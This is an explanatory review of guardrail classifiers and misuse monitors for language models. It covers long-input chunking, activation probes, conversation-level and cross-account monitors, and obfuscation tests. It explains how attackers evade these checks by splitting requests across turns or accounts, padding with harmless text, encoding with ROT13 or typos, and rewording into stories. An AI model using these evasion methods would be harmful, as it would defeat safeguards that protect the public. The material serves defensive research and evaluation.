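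The guardrail first classifies the whole input in the usual way. If it flags the input, that verdict stands. Otherwise the system looks up and applies the setting for the input's length and type. Averaged over the six guardrails, 128-word pieces worked best for inputs of 1,024 to 16,384 words, and 256-word pieces worked best for inputs of 32,768 words. For 256-word inputs, chunking lowered the F1 score at every piece length.

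The lookup table adds little, at least for chunking. One fixed setting achieved 20.4 points of the full system's 21.8-point gain, so an operator who wants a simpler system can omit the table.

### What the remedies gained

Chen and colleagues tested both remedies on the remaining 30% of the passages and on four other collections, two of long-context jailbreaks and two of answers they had lengthened with Wikipedia text. They measured recall on the jailbreaks, which are all harmful, and F1 on the other three tests, which mix harmful and harmless inputs. Averaged over the five tests and six guardrails, chunking raised scores by 21.8 points and sharpening by 12.6.

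| Guardrail | Average score before | Gain from chunking | Gain from sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuard V3 | 42.7 | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 39.1 | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.9 | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.4 | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 87.2 | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| PolyGuard | 82.3 | −0.1 | +1.3 |

After chunking, all six guardrails scored between 79 and 89, so chunking mostly raised the weak ones to the level of the strong ones. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard barely gained because they had much less to recover. Qwen3Guard's scores on the lengthened answers didn't change with chunking, presumably because its lookup table listed "no change" for answers.

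Some of the largest gains from chunking came from fixing unreadable output. YuFeng-XGuard's recall on one jailbreak collection rose from 11% to 100% with chunking, but without chunking, 88% of its outputs on that collection contained no readable verdict. On the other four tests, it gained an average of 6 points. An operator who already blocks inputs that get no readable verdict would see less improvement.

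The average gain from chunking is still about 22 points without the jailbreak collections, which contain only attacks and so can't measure false alarms. But F1 also gives little weight to false alarms when more than half of the inputs are harmful, as in the main benchmark. There, chunking increased the false-positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%, and sharpening increased it to 21.9%. In ordinary traffic, where harmful messages are rare, an extra 12 false alarms per 100 long documents would far outnumber the additional attacks caught.

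On the lengthened answers, sharpening reduced false positives from 26.3% to 20.4% in one collection and from 24.9% to 15.8% in the other. Sharpening never overturns a flag from the first pass, so the drop can't have come from clearing flagged inputs. Most likely, some safe inputs got a readable verdict only on the second pass, and the lack of one on the first had counted as a false alarm.

Chunking also takes more computation than a single check. It processes 1.4 times as many tokens for 256-word inputs and 2.9 times as many for 32,768-word inputs, compared with 1.5 and 1.8 times for sharpening. Chunking performed much better on the longest inputs, where the average F1 was 40.2 with no remedy, 56.2 with the best single setting for sharpening and 78.1 with the best piece length for chunking.

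### Probes that look for a local peak

An activation probe can search a long input without extra passes. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare several formulas for combining the guarded model's internal states into one score, *f*. In these formulas, xⱼ is the state at token *j*, a list of numbers from a middle layer of the model, and yⱼ is that state after a small neural network has transformed it. The probe learns the weights *w*, *q* and *v* in training, and *h* indexes its heads.

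- Mean: f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ
- Exponential moving average: Eⱼ = α(w·xⱼ) + (1 − α)Eⱼ₋₁, with E₀ = 0 and f = maxⱼ Eⱼ
- Attention: f = Σₕ [Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)]
- MultiMax: f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

In the earlier lemonade example, request tokens score +6 and gardening tokens score −2. The mean and the attention probe both average over the whole manual, so enough gardening text outweighs the request.

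Researchers at Anthropic proposed scoring long inputs with an exponential moving average, a running score that gives earlier tokens progressively less weight. With α at 0.5, the value in these tests, the newest token makes up half the score and all earlier tokens make up the other half. The running score stays near −2 in the gardening text, then rises to +2 at the first token of the request and +4 at the second. Because the probe keeps the highest value, the manual's length no longer matters. But a single stray gardening token that scores +6 also raises the running score to +2 and triggers a flag.

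In MultiMax, each head contributes the highest token score in the input instead of an average, so harmless text can't dilute a harmful request. But this causes more false alarms on long text, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.1% of long harmless prompts.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. With equal weights, one stray token at +6 among nine at −2 gives an average of −1.2, so the probe does not flag the input. Raising the average above zero would take three such tokens within one run. Ten consecutive tokens from the lemonade request average +6 however long the manual is.

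### Short prompts in training, long prompts in testing

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and a few multi-turn conversations, 3,175 examples in all. They set the thresholds using separate short prompts. The test set covered the same kinds of input and added long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks that another model had rewritten. No prompt appeared in more than one set. The long harmless prompts contained more than 900,000 tokens of computer code on average. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code.

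They avoided long training prompts because the internal states for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit into the processors' memory, and loading them in parts made training 22 times as expensive. The table compares the performance of probes trained on short prompts with that of an attention probe trained on long prompts and a prompted language model.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
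|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Exponential moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest ten-token average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention, long training prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

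The weighted error combines all the test categories. A false flag on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false flag on a harmless question about cybersecurity. Because of these weights, the exponential moving average scores worst here despite missing few attacks. It also flagged 75.4% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so its low miss rate on multi-turn attacks is weak evidence that it can recognise them.

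The ten-token probe came close to the attention probe trained on long prompts, without the 22-fold training cost. But small differences between the better probes mean little, because the test set was small. After Kramár and colleagues removed long attacks that overlapped with the training data, 436 remained, and most of the reported percentages are consistent with a test of only 231 attacks. If the test used 231, the gap between missing 1.7% and 3.0% is three prompts.

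The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to search about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the most successful ones. Its early designs included a variant of MultiMax. The final design had a weighted error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the ten-token probe's. That design wasn't trained on long prompts, but scores on long prompts helped guide the search, so its result is a less clean test of learning from short prompts alone.

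### Adding a language model

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest error in Kramár and colleagues' full results, although they claim in places that their probes outperform language models. Elsewhere they call the two "comparable", which is more accurate. The probe's advantage is that it costs less to run, so they put it before Flash in their two-threshold cascade.

The cascade achieved its lower error at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash alone. This is hard to reconcile with the main text, which says 8% of cases went to Flash, since those alone should cost about a twelfth as much as sending it every case. An appendix puts the share at about 3%, which is closer. Sending more cases to Flash increased the error, because the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong. Pairing the probe with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results at every level of spending, even though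 the cost estimate left out the tokens Pro used for reasoning.

The cost curve comes from trying different thresholds on the test data, so its best point may look slightly better than it would be in use. Still, the savings are large enough that even a sizeable error in the estimate would not erase them. The findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

An operator can reach costs between those of two pairs of thresholds by choosing between the pairs at random, but an attacker could then resubmit the same request until the chosen pair let it through. The setting with the lowest error needs no randomness.

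### When no single piece is enough

All these methods work only if some small part of the input contains enough evidence to justify a flag. The tests on long inputs largely guarantee this, because the testers inserted a complete harmful passage or request into harmless text. The results show that the methods can find such a passage, but not that they can detect harm in long inputs generally.

An attacker can reword a request so that even the piece containing it looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short attack as a narrative, and checked that the answers were still harmful. The ten-token probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, compared with 8.6% of the originals. Flash missed 20.7% of the rewritten attacks. Gemini rewrote each attack only once, without revising it in response to the defence. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques "do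 not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks" and cite research arguing that such a reduction may be impossible.

Piecewise detection also fails when the evidence is spread thinly. Suppose the lemonade request is scattered through the gardening manual, with a question about lemon juice in chapter two, one about sugar in chapter nine and one about water in chapter fifteen. If the classifier scores each of these pieces 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the manual passes, and it would pass even with ten such pieces, because only the highest score counts. Lowering the threshold below 0.3 would catch the manual but also flag many harmless documents that mention lemons. Longer pieces could bring the questions together, but would dilute them with more gardening text.

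*HaloGuard 1.0* describes this kind of attack and credits the sliding window with catching it. A window can catch the attack only if it contains enough of the request, and a 4,096-token window never contains questions that are several chapters apart. Splitting an exchange across windows causes a similar problem, because a list of quantities halfway through an answer may look harmless without the question that prompted it.

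Probes have an advantage here, since the guarded model's state at each token can reflect the text before it. A state in chapter fifteen could therefore carry information from chapters two and nine, even if the probe averages only ten tokens at a time. The closest available test of whether this helps is the set of multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and become explicitly malicious over several turns. The ten-token probe missed 26.3% of them, about three times its miss rate on short attacks. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help. But in every test conversation the user eventually stated the harmful purpose, and a user who never does so would probably be harder to catch.

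## Split intent and monitors that follow the conversation

A user who asks about lemon juice on Monday, sugar on Tuesday and the balance of sour and sweet on Wednesday never sends a message that breaks the lemonade rule. A guardrail classifier that judges messages one at a time can classify each one correctly and still let the user collect the whole recipe. To detect the goal, a monitor has to consider the messages together, possibly across several conversations or even accounts.

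### What makes intent split

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define the pattern formally. A user with a harmful goal *h* sends requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ such that

*q*₁ ∪ *q*₂ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₖ ⊨ *h*, and *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*.

Here ⊨ means "accomplishes", so the requests achieve the goal together but none achieves it alone. The probability of a harmful goal is close to zero given only the latest message, but approaches one given the whole conversation so far.

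The definition allows a request that reveals half the recipe or breaks some other rule, as long as that request does not achieve *h* by itself. The user can also put all the pieces into one prompt, which at least lets the classifier process them together.

In gradual escalation, later messages are harmful in themselves. A user might start with the history of soft drinks, move on to what children sell at roadside stalls, and finally ask for a lemonade recipe. The last message breaks the rule on its own, so a classifier that judges only that message has a fair chance of catching it. The multi-turn attacks in Kramár and colleagues' tests of probes worked this way.

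Published results on multi-turn attacks often mix the two. Cisco, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, describes attackers who "decompose tasks across turns, adopt personas, and escalate gradually". For *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report published in May, Cisco researchers tested 15 closed models. Cisco says they used 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks spread over 1,456 conversations. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against six of the models. The figures come from SiliconANGLE (2026), except for Nova 2 Lite's conversations, which DIGIT reported.

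| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (non-reasoning) | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

These figures measure the models' own refusals, not the performance of separate classifiers, and they do not show how much of the increase came from splitting. They do support Conley and Chang's argument that single-prompt results may not be enough to base safety decisions on. Nova 2 Lite did about as badly as Grok on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models in conversation.

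### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose one user in 10,000 wants the forbidden recipe, and each message about lemons, sugar or sourness is three times likelier to come from such a user than from anyone else. By Bayes' rule, each message multiplies the odds by three:

odds after *n* messages = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 3ⁿ

| Messages | Probability that the user wants the recipe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.3% |
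| 5 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 18% |
| 9 | 66% |

A classifier that scores each message separately never gives a score above 0.03%. When the evidence is added up across the conversation, there is reason for concern by the seventh message, even though no single message is more suspicious than the others.

Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the messages are independent pieces of evidence. In practice, harmless users who ask about lemon juice are more likely to ask about sugar too, because people who cook with lemons usually need it. If a misuser is only 1.5 times as likely as a harmless user to send each message after the first, given the earlier ones, seven messages give a probability of about 0.3% instead of 18%.

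Even at 18%, about four in five of the people who fit the pattern are harmless. If 100 of a million users want the recipe and half of them send the seven messages, then about 230 harmless users send them too, including cookery students and people making lemon tart. Some of these harmless users will keep fitting the pattern however long the monitor tracks them. For example, someone writing a book about citrus desserts will ask more questions about lemons and sugar than any misuser.

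### Monitors that reread the conversation

A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier messages, such as a running score or a list of the most suspicious messages. The simplest version, a sequential monitor, keeps the whole conversation and judges it again after each new message.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed monitors of this type in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). According to Pramod and colleagues, its dataset includes harmful tasks for AI agents (language models that use tools such as email and web search) split into requests that look harmless, with people checking the results. The agent portion has 582 harmful sequences and 583 harmless ones. The monitor is a prompted language model that receives the user's messages and the tools' output so far and returns the probability that the user's goal is malicious. Its nine prompts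 range from a plain question to one that has the model list up to five hypotheses about the user's goal and rate each for harm.

The 2025 paper reports that sequential monitors work well even on cheap models, and Pramod and colleagues found the same in their own tests on the same sequences. They measured AUC (also called AUROC), where 0.5 is no better than chance. On all nine models that ran both versions, a monitor given the whole conversation had an AUC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than one given only the assistant's current message. The whole-conversation monitor reached 0.94 even on a model with just 2 billion parameters.

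Cheap models matter because rereading a conversation is expensive. A monitor that judges each of *N* equally long messages once processes *N* messages' worth of text, while one that rereads the conversation after every message processes *N*(*N* + 1) ÷ 2. For a conversation of 30 messages, about the average for the harmful sequences in these tests, the rereading monitor processes 465 messages' worth of text instead of 30. Judging only after the assistant's messages lowers the cost, and so does using a cheaper model. Pramod and colleagues estimate that the price per token differs by roughly a factor of ten between tiers of model.

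A user can also insert unrelated harmless tasks between the pieces. In the arithmetic above, a message that everyone is equally likely to send does not change the odds. But Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues found that such tasks made the harmful goal harder for actual monitors to recognise. Pramod and colleagues repeated the test by inserting a harmless request into each gap with a probability of one half, which lengthened the average harmful conversation from 30 messages to 42. With Gemma 4, an open model from Google, as the monitor, recall fell by 1 to 5 percentage points. The loss in *LongGuard* was much larger, at 50 points, but its longest inputs were almost entirely filler. Filler made up little more than a quarter of these conversations, and a more patient user could add far more.

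### The harm window

Most tests count a flag anywhere in a harmful conversation as a success. Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford also check whether the flag comes at the right time. Their benchmark turns the 582 harmful sequences into full conversations, each with three to thirteen requests and a median of seven. Gemma 4 wrote the assistant's side and simulated the tools.

Suppose an assistant under the lemonade rule can send email. At message 6 it looks up the price of lemons. At message 14 it says it will email the sugar quantities to the user's friend, and does so. At message 21 it says it will send the complete recipe, and at message 22 it makes the tool call to send it. The harm window starts when the assistant first commits to a concretely harmful action and ends with the call that carries out the overall goal, so here it runs from message 14 to message 22. A monitor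 that first flags the conversation at message 6 is early, and one that first flags it at message 25 is late. The median window in the benchmark is ten messages long.

Of the 17 monitor configurations, 14 are prompted language models and three use ready-made guardrail classifiers. The prompted monitors differ mainly in what they judge. A content-framed monitor judges whether the tasks in the conversation, taken together, show malicious intent. An action-framed monitor judges the assistant's latest action and uses the rest of the conversation as context. An extract-and-evaluate monitor uses one model call to pick out suspicious quotations and a second to judge them alongside the user's first message, without the rest of the conversation.

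The table shows results with Gemma 4 as the monitor, at thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. The last column is the share of harmful conversations first flagged inside the window.

| Monitor | AUC | Recall | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's current message only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Sequential, content-framed | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Sequential, action-framed | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
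| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' plain prompt | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |
| The same prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 0.958 | 94.9% | 26.1% |

The two framings have nearly equal AUC and recall. Pramod and colleagues prefer the action-framed one because it also handles prompt injection, in which the malicious instruction comes from an outside source, such as an email the assistant opens. On the injection tests, the action-framed monitor had an AUC of 0.985, while the content-framed monitor scored 0.521, barely better than chance. Judging the content could not separate harmful cases from harmless ones because every test contained a malicious instruction, including the harmless cases in which the assistant ignored it.

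The monitor in the first row does surprisingly well without memory, since the assistant's current message should reveal little when intent is perfectly split. However, in 636 of the 1,059 harmful conversations with a labelled window, the assistant took a concretely harmful step before the one that committed it to the overall goal. The benchmark therefore mixes split intent with steps that look bad on their own. Real misuse probably does too, but these scores may overstate how well the monitors would do against a user who splits the task more carefully.

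The permitted rate of false alarms is also very high. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, only about one in a thousand of the content-framed monitor's flags would be correct. A stricter limit is often impossible because the monitors give many harmless conversations the highest score. At a 2% limit, five of the six combinations of three core monitors and two threats had no usable threshold.

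Ready-made classifiers performed fairly well on the conversations without inserted tasks. Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 83% with its own categories and 89% with the benchmark's policy instead, and Qwen3Guard had 69%. Gemma detected 81% of the same conversations when given only the assistant's current message.

### Why timing changes the verdict

Nearly all the flags outside the window come too early. How much that matters depends on what the operator does with a flag.

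Part of the problem is how the benchmark counts flags. The content-framed monitor scores the user's messages as well as the assistant's, and it often flags the request just before the assistant's first harmful commitment. That flag gets no credit because the window has not opened yet, though most operators would be glad of a flag one message before the harm. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the scores on the assistant's messages, the monitor's share of well-timed flags rose from 16.6% to 41.0%.

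Other early flags fall on preparation. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 flags that came well before the window, seven from each of three monitors. Eighteen were on preparatory steps, such as drafting a deceptive message without sending it, which the labelling rules exclude from the window. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the window was labelled as starting too late, and one was groundless. Claude Opus 5 decided where each window began, and a second model that labelled 40 of the conversations chose exactly the same message in 27, so the labels are uncertain.

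So the monitors' predictions of where the conversation was heading were mostly right. That would justify sending it to a reviewer, but it is a weaker reason to stop an agent automatically, because the assistant might still have refused. Pramod and colleagues tested versions of the conversations in which the assistant declines at the first harmful step. The action-framed monitors still flagged 28 to 48% of them on most models, and the content-framed monitor flagged 82 to 99% on nine of the ten models. The refusal itself made the content-framed monitor more likely to flag a conversation, since a message that declines to help with fraud mentions fraud. The benchmark counts these flags as false alarms, although an operator looking for misusers might want to know who asked for help with fraud, even if the assistant refused.

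The results also depend on how the threshold is chosen. The figures in the table use the best threshold for each measure, chosen after the fact. Pramod and colleagues also set thresholds in advance on a tenth of the harmless conversations and averaged the results over 500 random splits. With these thresholds, 36% of extract-and-evaluate's first flags fell in the window, compared with 33% for the monitor without memory, 26% for the action-framed sequential monitor and about 4% for the content-framed one. Memory seems to make a monitor flag conversations sooner, as intended, but this lowers its score on a benchmark that gives no credit for early flags.

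### One user, many sessions

Rereading the conversation doesn't help when the user starts a new one for each question. Two papers led by Davis Brown of the University of Pennsylvania study this problem, one across a single user's sessions and the other across groups of accounts.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) first tested Llama Guard 3 as a classifier of single prompts. It had to distinguish pieces of technical questions that safety-trained models refuse from pieces of similar questions that the models answer. Its AUC was 0.60, only slightly better than chance, compared with 0.71 for ordinary jailbreak prompts. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the same data raised the AUC to 0.76 for the pieces and 0.89 for the jailbreak prompts. The fine-tuning test favors the classifier, because a defender seldom has samples of the exact attack.

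They then judged users instead of individual prompts. A simple monitor keeps a rolling window of the user's latest queries, fewer than 100 because of the classifier's input limit. It worked when about half of the queries were harmful. But users could evade it by spreading noise flooding over their history instead of putting it in one long prompt, because adding many harmless queries pushed the harmful ones out of the window.

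The remedy resembles the probes that keep the highest score. A first classifier scores every prompt, and the system stores each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old. With each new prompt, a second classifier judges the stored ones together. If it labels the user harmful, the system refuses all further requests from that account.

| Second classifier | AUC, single prompts | AUC, stored prompts |
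|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model was worse at judging single prompts but much better at connecting them. A small classifier that judges single prompts well may therefore be a poor choice for connecting them.

Adding enough harmless queries still increased false alarms considerably. One likely reason is that the buffer makes people who send many prompts look more suspicious. The 30 most suspicious of 400 harmless prompts will usually look worse than the 30 most suspicious of 40.

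The simulated users also differ from real ones because Brown and colleagues assembled each history by drawing prompts at random. The histories therefore lack the continuity of a real person's work on a project. That continuity might make a harmful plan easier to detect, or it might make legitimate research look like a harmful plan.

Splitting a request can also leave the misuser with less accurate answers. Brown and colleagues found this when they compared asking in pieces with asking outright, using questions that a model was willing to answer directly.

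### What providers report about accounts

A monitor of this kind needs a stable way to identify the user. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined misuser can switch accounts, but note that each new account takes effort and may need a different means of payment or verification. Rapid switching may also look unusual. They suggest that providers could make disposable accounts harder to get by checking identities or payments more strictly, possibly following the customer checks that banks must carry out.

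Disclosures from providers suggest that they can act against accounts. Both papers discuss a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025. The attackers, who had about thirty targets, used software outside the model to break the operation into small tasks that looked like routine defensive work. Anthropic identified the misuse by connecting evidence from separate sessions, and banned the accounts. In February 2025, OpenAI reported people who used its models at each stage of fraudulent job applications, though a request for a cover letter or for help with an interview question is ordinary by itself.

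These cases are weak evidence of how often such monitoring works, since companies can describe only the campaigns they have found. According to Brown and colleagues, Anthropic's report also doesn't specify how the attackers spread their activity across identities.

### Many accounts

If the lemon, sugar and sourness questions come from three accounts, even a complete history of each user contains only one of them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that connects requests by their content instead of by who sent them.

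An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. An embedding model then turns the request and its context into a list of numbers, which the system compares with the centres of clusters of similar traffic. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Each cluster stores its most suspicious entries, without duplicates. The system calls a language model if the new request is fairly suspicious by itself, or if the highest scores in the cluster total more than a threshold and enough of them are individually high. The language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier entries and decides whether to allow it.

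Three lemonade questions that score 0.3 each would individually pass a classifier with a threshold of 0.5. In one cluster, their scores add up to 0.9, which might be enough for the language model to examine them together. Comparing each request with a limited number of cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation, so the added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests.

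Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated cyberattacks that an agent had split across many accounts, mixed with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
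| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At a looser setting with the larger background, the new monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns and refused something in 4.30% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor would have had to refuse something in 9.01% of harmless conversations to catch as many campaigns. Its detection time, which the paper measures in harmful steps, was also longer, at 37.2 against 25.4 for the new monitor. Part of that difference comes from the campaigns the ordinary monitor missed altogether, which are counted at their full length.

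Connecting accounts helps, but less than the paper's introduction suggests. Brown and colleagues say there that an ordinary monitor catches attacks spread over accounts only a fifth as often as earlier attacks, but that figure comes from a separate experiment. In the direct comparison, the ordinary monitor already caught more than half of the campaigns, and connecting accounts added 6 to 12 percentage points. A campaign also counted as caught if one request was refused, which is a modest standard because the attacker might rephrase the request or try again from another account.

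Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. A plausible explanation is that clusters fill up with innocent users. Among millions of people, several will always ask about lemons and sugar on the same afternoon, and their scores add up just as a misuser's do. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the harmless background would be a hundred times larger than the largest Brown and colleagues tested.

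Six red-teamers, who knew how the monitor worked and could see its scores, spent two months attacking successive versions from 1,159 user IDs. They found that changing the vocabulary could scatter related requests across neighbouring clusters, so the final version checks several clusters at once. They also found that ambiguous entries stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The monitor flagged all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation, and 82% of the 644 in which they planted text to mislead the monitor.

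The monitor also caught many ordinary jailbreaks, which Brown and colleagues had not expected. People who develop a jailbreak try variants of it, often from several accounts, and the variants end up in the same cluster. The rate of flags rose steadily with the amount of related activity in other sessions, but within a single conversation it stopped rising after about 8,000 tokens. Brown and colleagues say their monitor does not solve the problem, because someone who works hard enough at disguising the pieces can still complete part of a task.

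### Privacy and false accusation

All these gains depend on keeping and comparing what people write. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and regard its false alarms as both an ethical and a technical matter. A classifier that judges single messages can discard each one immediately, but a per-user buffer keeps the 30 prompts that look worst, possibly for years. These may include a novelist's research or a frightened person's medical questions. With a monitor that works across accounts, the system may also refuse one person's request partly because of what strangers wrote.

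A false alarm also does more harm when a monitor flags a user instead of a single message. People can rephrase a message that a classifier wrongly blocks, but those whom a user-level monitor wrongly labels as misusers lose their accounts, and may find it hard to appeal when no single message was at fault. People whose work resembles the harmful pattern, such as security testers and biologists, are most at risk. Stricter identity checks would make the monitors more effective, but everyone would have to go through them, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

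Linking accounts is easier to justify when the harm is severe, such as a cyberattack, and when few innocent people fit the pattern. But even at the stricter setting, the cross-account monitor refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. Anthropic's production system flags 0.05% of exchanges, although an exchange is a smaller unit than a conversation. An operator would have to reduce false alarms a great deal before letting such a monitor refuse requests on its own.

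A flag could lead to human review or closer monitoring instead of a ban. In the worked example, an operator who bans everyone flagged at the seventh message bans between four and five harmless users for every misuser. A reviewer could spare most of the harmless users, but would have to read the histories of about 280 people, 230 of whom had done nothing wrong. If the operator waits for two more messages, only about one flag in three is false, but by then the misuser may already have the recipe.

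## Obfuscated phrasing and training against it

Obfuscated phrasing hides a complete request in a single message, using wording that the guarded model can interpret but the guardrail classifier can't. Monitoring the whole conversation doesn't help if the monitor can't identify the topic.

### Where the meaning gets lost

| What changes | The lemonade request in disguise | Where the classifier loses the meaning |
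|---|---|---|
| Characters and spelling | "lemnoade", "l3monade", "l e m o n a d e" | Tokenisation |
| Encoding or language | "yrzbanqr", or the whole request in Bengali | Training coverage |
| Meaning | A poem about a sun-coloured fruit, or a food technologist's question about acidity and sugar content | Inference |

Changing how a word is spelled changes the tokens the classifier receives. A tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list, and "lemonade" might be one or two of those pieces. With spaces between the letters, it becomes eight single-letter tokens, each common in harmless text, and no longer contains the pieces the classifier learned to associate with the rule. A larger model has usually been trained on more typos and spelled-out words, and has more computation available for putting the letters back together.

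Encodings and other languages can evade a classifier because of gaps in its training. "Yrzbanqr", for example, is "lemonade" with every letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet. General-purpose models learn such codes from the web, along with dozens of languages. But a classifier fine-tuned on English safety data may never have been trained on a Bengali request labeled "harmful", even if the underlying model can handle some Bengali.

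Metaphor, verse, fiction and professional jargon can disguise a request without changing the spelling of any word. For example, a user might ask for a story in which a stallholder teaches her granddaughter to make the family's yellow drink, with quantities. Every word is familiar and harmless, so the classifier has to infer that the story would contain a lemonade recipe. If the request were phrased in a technologist's jargon, the classifier would also need some chemistry. More capable models can interpret more jargon and follow more steps of inference, but a classifier has to do this in a fraction of a second, often while producing only one token.

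### Fifteen guardrails and altered prompts

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested all three kinds of disguise in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. They used 13 guardrail models, plus the general-purpose model Mistral 7B with two different moderation prompts. The test set had 100 plainly harmful English prompts and 100 harmless ones.

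They put one typo in each keyword, or camouflaged the keywords, for example by removing vowels, spacing out letters or replacing letters with digits. They also encoded whole prompts in three ways. They rewrote the harmful prompts in veiled language, such as euphemism and metaphor, and did this by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that the classifiers missed. "Worst case" means that a prompt counts as missed if any variant of that alteration got past the classifier.

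| Alteration | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | ShieldGemma (9B) | Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) | Mean of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 28 | 1 | 7.1 |
| Mixed typos | 8 | 40 | 2 | 17.2 |
| Typos, worst case | 20 | 48 | 5 | 31.3 |
| Camouflaged keywords, worst case | 32 | 64 | 4 | 41.5 |
| Letters shifted by thirteen | 74 | 100 | 21 | 75.1 |
| Veiled wording | 32 | 49 | 6 | 30.5 |

Larger classifiers caught more harmful prompts with typos, but hardly any more with veiled wording. In the worst case for typos, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 missed 44% of harmful prompts and the 8-billion-parameter version missed 20%. With veiled wording, they missed 34% and 32%. The smaller version of ShieldGemma missed 51% of the veiled prompts and the larger missed 49%. Interpreting metaphors may require a bigger increase in model size than these, or a different kind of training.

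IBM's Granite Guardian models appear much more robust than the others, but results on harmless prompts show that this is partly because they tend to flag odd text even when it is harmless. These results are for the 8-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian 3.1.

| Alteration | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces between letters | 1% | 0% |
| Mixed typos | 2% | 12% |
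| Vowels removed | 0% | 49% |
| Digits for letters | 0% | 92% |
| Letters as number codes | 0% | 100% |
| Morse code | 100% | 0% |

Granite Guardian seems to be able to read spaced-out words, because it still separates harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. It flags every prompt written in number codes and none written in Morse code, so in both cases its verdict depends only on how the text looks. A test with only harmful prompts would have suggested that it could read number codes. The study didn't include euphemistic versions of the harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the classifier identifies what a euphemism means or simply flags euphemistic wording.

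Similarly, when requests were placed inside a published story template, four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of the harmful ones but often flagged every harmless one. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the template but kept its logic, the same models missed between 29% and 98% of harmful requests in the worst case. The models had probably learned the template's wording in training.

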